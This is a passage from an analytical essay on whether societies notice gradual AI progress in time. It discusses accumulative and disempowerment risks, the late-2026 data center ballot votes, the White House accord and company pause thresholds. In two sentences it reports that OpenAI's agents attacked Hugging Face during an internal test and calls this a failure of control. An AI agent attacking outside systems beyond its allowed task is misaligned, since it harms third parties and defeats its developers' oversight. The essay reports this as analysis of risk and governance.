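Y2K was also unusually easy to act on. Everyone knew the date, each company knew which software it owned, and a programmer could check whether a repair had worked. Schubert notes that people are more likely to sleepwalk into a disaster when they can't see it in time or can't do much about it once they see it. AI risk has no agreed date, and a company that slows down can't be sure its rivals will too. Schubert presents the bias as a reason for less pessimism, but only as one consideration among several, and it shouldn't carry more weight than that.

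### Harms that add up

Other writers think gradual progress is itself the danger. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a very powerful AI suddenly takes over, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative kind, smaller AI-related harms weaken society's ability to recover until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. She calls this a boiling frog scenario.

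A simple model with invented numbers shows where a shifting baseline would matter. Suppose a society starts with 100 points of resilience. AI-related disruption removes 10 points a year and routine repairs restore 7, so resilience falls by 3 points a year and reaches 40 after 20 years, low enough for a shock the society could once have survived to destroy it.

Suppose people make extra repairs when they notice damage, restoring one more point a year for every 10 points they believe they have lost. If they compare the present with the original 100, resilience stops falling at 70, because a loss of 30 points leads them to make the 3 points of extra repairs needed each year. If their baseline instead follows resilience downwards with a T of five years, as in the earlier model of felt novelty, they never see a loss of more than about 10 points. They therefore make at most about one point of extra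 repairs a year, and resilience still falls to 40 after about 28 years, eight years later than it would without those repairs.

Kasirzadeh's argument doesn't need every premise of the habituation argument. The steps that matter to her are harms, which AI could cause even if its capability stopped growing. People could also be alarmed by each harm and still treat it as a separate problem. In her scenario for 2040, hacked household devices look like isolated breaches at first, and a pattern appears only later.

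However, some of what she describes would be very hard to overlook. By 2040 in the same scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Mass unemployment leads to street protests, so she has to explain why they would fail.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI replaces people in these roles, voting and protest may continue but carry less weight. For example, a dockworkers' strike that would once have closed a port would stop only a tenth of the work if AI did the rest.

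Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, where rulers are less responsive to citizens because they depend less on taxing them. They also argue that the usual remedies can backfire. If a government supports people who have lost their jobs, those people come to depend on it just when it no longer depends on them. Meanwhile, the economy might be growing quickly, so standard measures would show nothing wrong.

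This supports the conclusion that societies act too late, but it does not depend on anyone having stopped worrying. People could remember 2023 perfectly and be deeply worried, yet have lost the means to act. Better records of AI's past would not solve that problem; people would have to use their influence while they still had it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both accounts for including feedback that makes matters worse but leaving out feedback that slows the process. In the resilience example, this would mean leaving out the extra repairs. As examples of slowing feedback, he cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike over AI in 2023. He adds that people now losing work to AI are often highly skilled and may be better placed to organise. He expects that anticipation of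 very powerful AI could cause social upheaval before such AI exists. Societies would then act early, though not necessarily wisely.

Jedlička's criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest, but they expect a government with advanced AI to be able to predict and suppress it. Jedlička concedes that the Luddites' direct impact was mostly short-lived and that today's protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. He and Kulveit and colleagues mainly disagree about whether resistance will become effective before people lose their leverage, and historical comparisons can't settle that.

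### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see less cause for alarm. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies but which people managed with ordinary tools such as laws and safety standards. In a slide presentation of the same argument, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates the invention of a method, the products companies build with it, and its spread through society. Each moves at its own speed, and he sees a big gap between models and useful products.

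On this view, much of what looks like habituation is reasonable. A hospital manager may ignore a model's record benchmark score because she knows that her hospital will take years to buy, test and approve any product built on that model. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that AI improves in small steps and that people judge it against recent AI, but they reject the argument's assumption that the level AI has reached, or soon will reach, deserves alarm.

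*AI is not normal technology* replies that gradual effects don't make a technology normal, because AI's effects may arrive gradually at first and still become unlike anything before them.

Slow adoption protects well against some dangers but hardly at all against others. AI can't replace most accountants until most firms have adopted it. But a single person could use a model to help make a weapon, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. So Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a better reason to be calm about sudden mass unemployment than about misuse or loss of control. The argument would be weaker for unemployment too if AI began adapting products and persuading organisations to buy them.

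### What voters and governments did in late 2026

The elections of November 3, 2026 seem at first to show that Americans had not been passive about gradual AI progress. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counted 47 local ballot measures in ten states about data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services. The side that wanted to restrict them won 46. (Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) relays a count of 41 by CNBC.) The restricting side took 73% of about 260,000 votes.

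These places aren't representative of the country, because towns where nobody objects to data centers seldom vote on them. Where votes did take place, opposition was strong. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% of voters chose to overturn the council's rezoning of the land, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer.

Very little of this seems to have been a response to what AI can do. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists concerns about electricity costs, local control and the rapid expansion of AI infrastructure. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility bills and pollution, and notes that Black environmental organisers had fought such projects for years. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026)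 reports that data centers featured in several statewide campaigns in Texas, where the winning Senate candidate wanted to end a tax exemption for them projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion. An organiser in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters had linked such subsidies to the closure of their schools.

Lundry concludes that "this wasn't an AI election" but one about affordability. National polling is consistent with this. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten named the state of democracy.

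The restricting side averaged 76% where the ballot used the words "data center" and 64% where it didn't, which might suggest a dislike of AI itself. But the second group has only nine measures, including the only defeat, in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three quarters of 430 voters rejected a rule on large industrial projects in general. Without Harwood, that group's average rises to about 69%, and the gap shrinks from 12 points to 7. Voters may also be more likely to support a restriction when the ballot names a specific nuisance than when it proposes an abstract rule.

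If every new data center halved its neighbours' electricity bills and used no local water, much of this opposition would probably disappear, even though the AI would be just as capable. If AI stopped improving tomorrow but bills kept rising, the opposition would continue. Researchers could test which of the two motives is stronger by checking whether support for restrictions was higher where electricity prices had risen most or where AI had replaced the most workers.

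The votes could still slow AI down by making computing capacity harder to build. In that case a society would have restrained a dangerous technology without being alarmed by the danger, which the habituation argument doesn't allow for. This protection would be unreliable, though, because a company can escape it by paying more for electricity or building somewhere else.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is closer to a response to AI itself. It is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?*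 (2026), the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, so the accord's name does not indicate how capable AI has become.

The companies signed the accord ten weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a week before OpenAI released its hundreds of mathematical results, so the accord can't have been a reaction to those results. It could have been a reaction to the attack, but the timing alone doesn't prove that, and the attack was a failure of control as well as a display of ability.

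On November 23, UN secretary-general António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The call has not yet produced a framework. A year would be quick for diplomacy, but if METR's time horizon keeps doubling about every six months, as it did between GPT-4 and GPT-5, agents will handle tasks about four times as long by his deadline.

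Governments did act in late 2026, which counts against the simple story that nobody reacts until it is too late. But the ballot measures were mostly a response to local costs, and the commitments that Reuters describes are tied to dates rather than to what AI models can do, so a jump in capability in January would not change those dates.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

If people can't rely on their sense of alarm, they can decide beforehand what would be too much. A company might promise that once a model passes a certain test, it will stop training more capable models until it has better safeguards. The decision to stop then depends on the test result, even if the company's staff have got used to the last model. A threshold also turns a slow rise into a yes-or-no event, which people notice more easily, as the experiment with the frozen lake showed.

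The promise has to specify both a measurement and an action. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI wrote that it would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and dangers of releasing models shifted. It gave no measure of that balance, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it has shifted. The document also called for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run.

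Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress that AI itself has accelerated, which is met if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it. Anthropic declared the threshold met on November 10, 2026, in an amended filing for its stock market listing. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what current models had done.

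The threshold worked fairly well as a measurement. An organisation used to rapid progress might have waited for proof, but Anthropic didn't. Outside pressure may have helped. Five days earlier, METR had published an estimate, based partly on Anthropic's internal data, that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Outsiders therefore can't fully check either judgement.

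Anthropic's action was weaker than its declaration that the threshold had been met. It had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause nine months earlier, in February 2026. It released Fable 5.2 the day before the declaration and went public nine days after it.

The word "unilateral" suggests that Anthropic dropped the commitments because a company that stops while its rivals continue loses money and influence without making the world much safer. That would differ from the normalization of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA, which would require Anthropic to have loosened its limit because earlier exceptions had ended well. The competitive reason may be sound, but the company could have foreseen it when it made the promise. It also applies at every later threshold, so a promise that depends on one company's willingness to fall behind is likely to fail when keeping it would hurt the company.

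A promise can be useful to others even after a company withdraws it. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the organisers of a statement against the company cited the February decision. They could point to a written commitment and a date instead of relying on memory for what Anthropic used to believe.

Competing companies might be more likely to keep a conditional promise, because none would have to fall behind alone. Each company could agree to pause if a model passed a given test, provided that the others had agreed to do the same and outside auditors could check. The auditors required under the White House accord could do some of the checking, but someone would first have to settle on the test and on what happens when a model passes it.

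Thresholds are also more likely to hold if the people who set them aren't the ones who lose by keeping them. Some of the November ballot measures ban data centers above a certain size or power, and a developer can't withdraw such a limit when a rival builds faster. But electricity is a poor measure of capability. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that the cost of a given level of AI ability had been falling about fortyfold a year. If even part of that drop comes from models that need less computing, a data center that stays within its limit could run far more capable AI each year without its neighbours seeing any change in the building.
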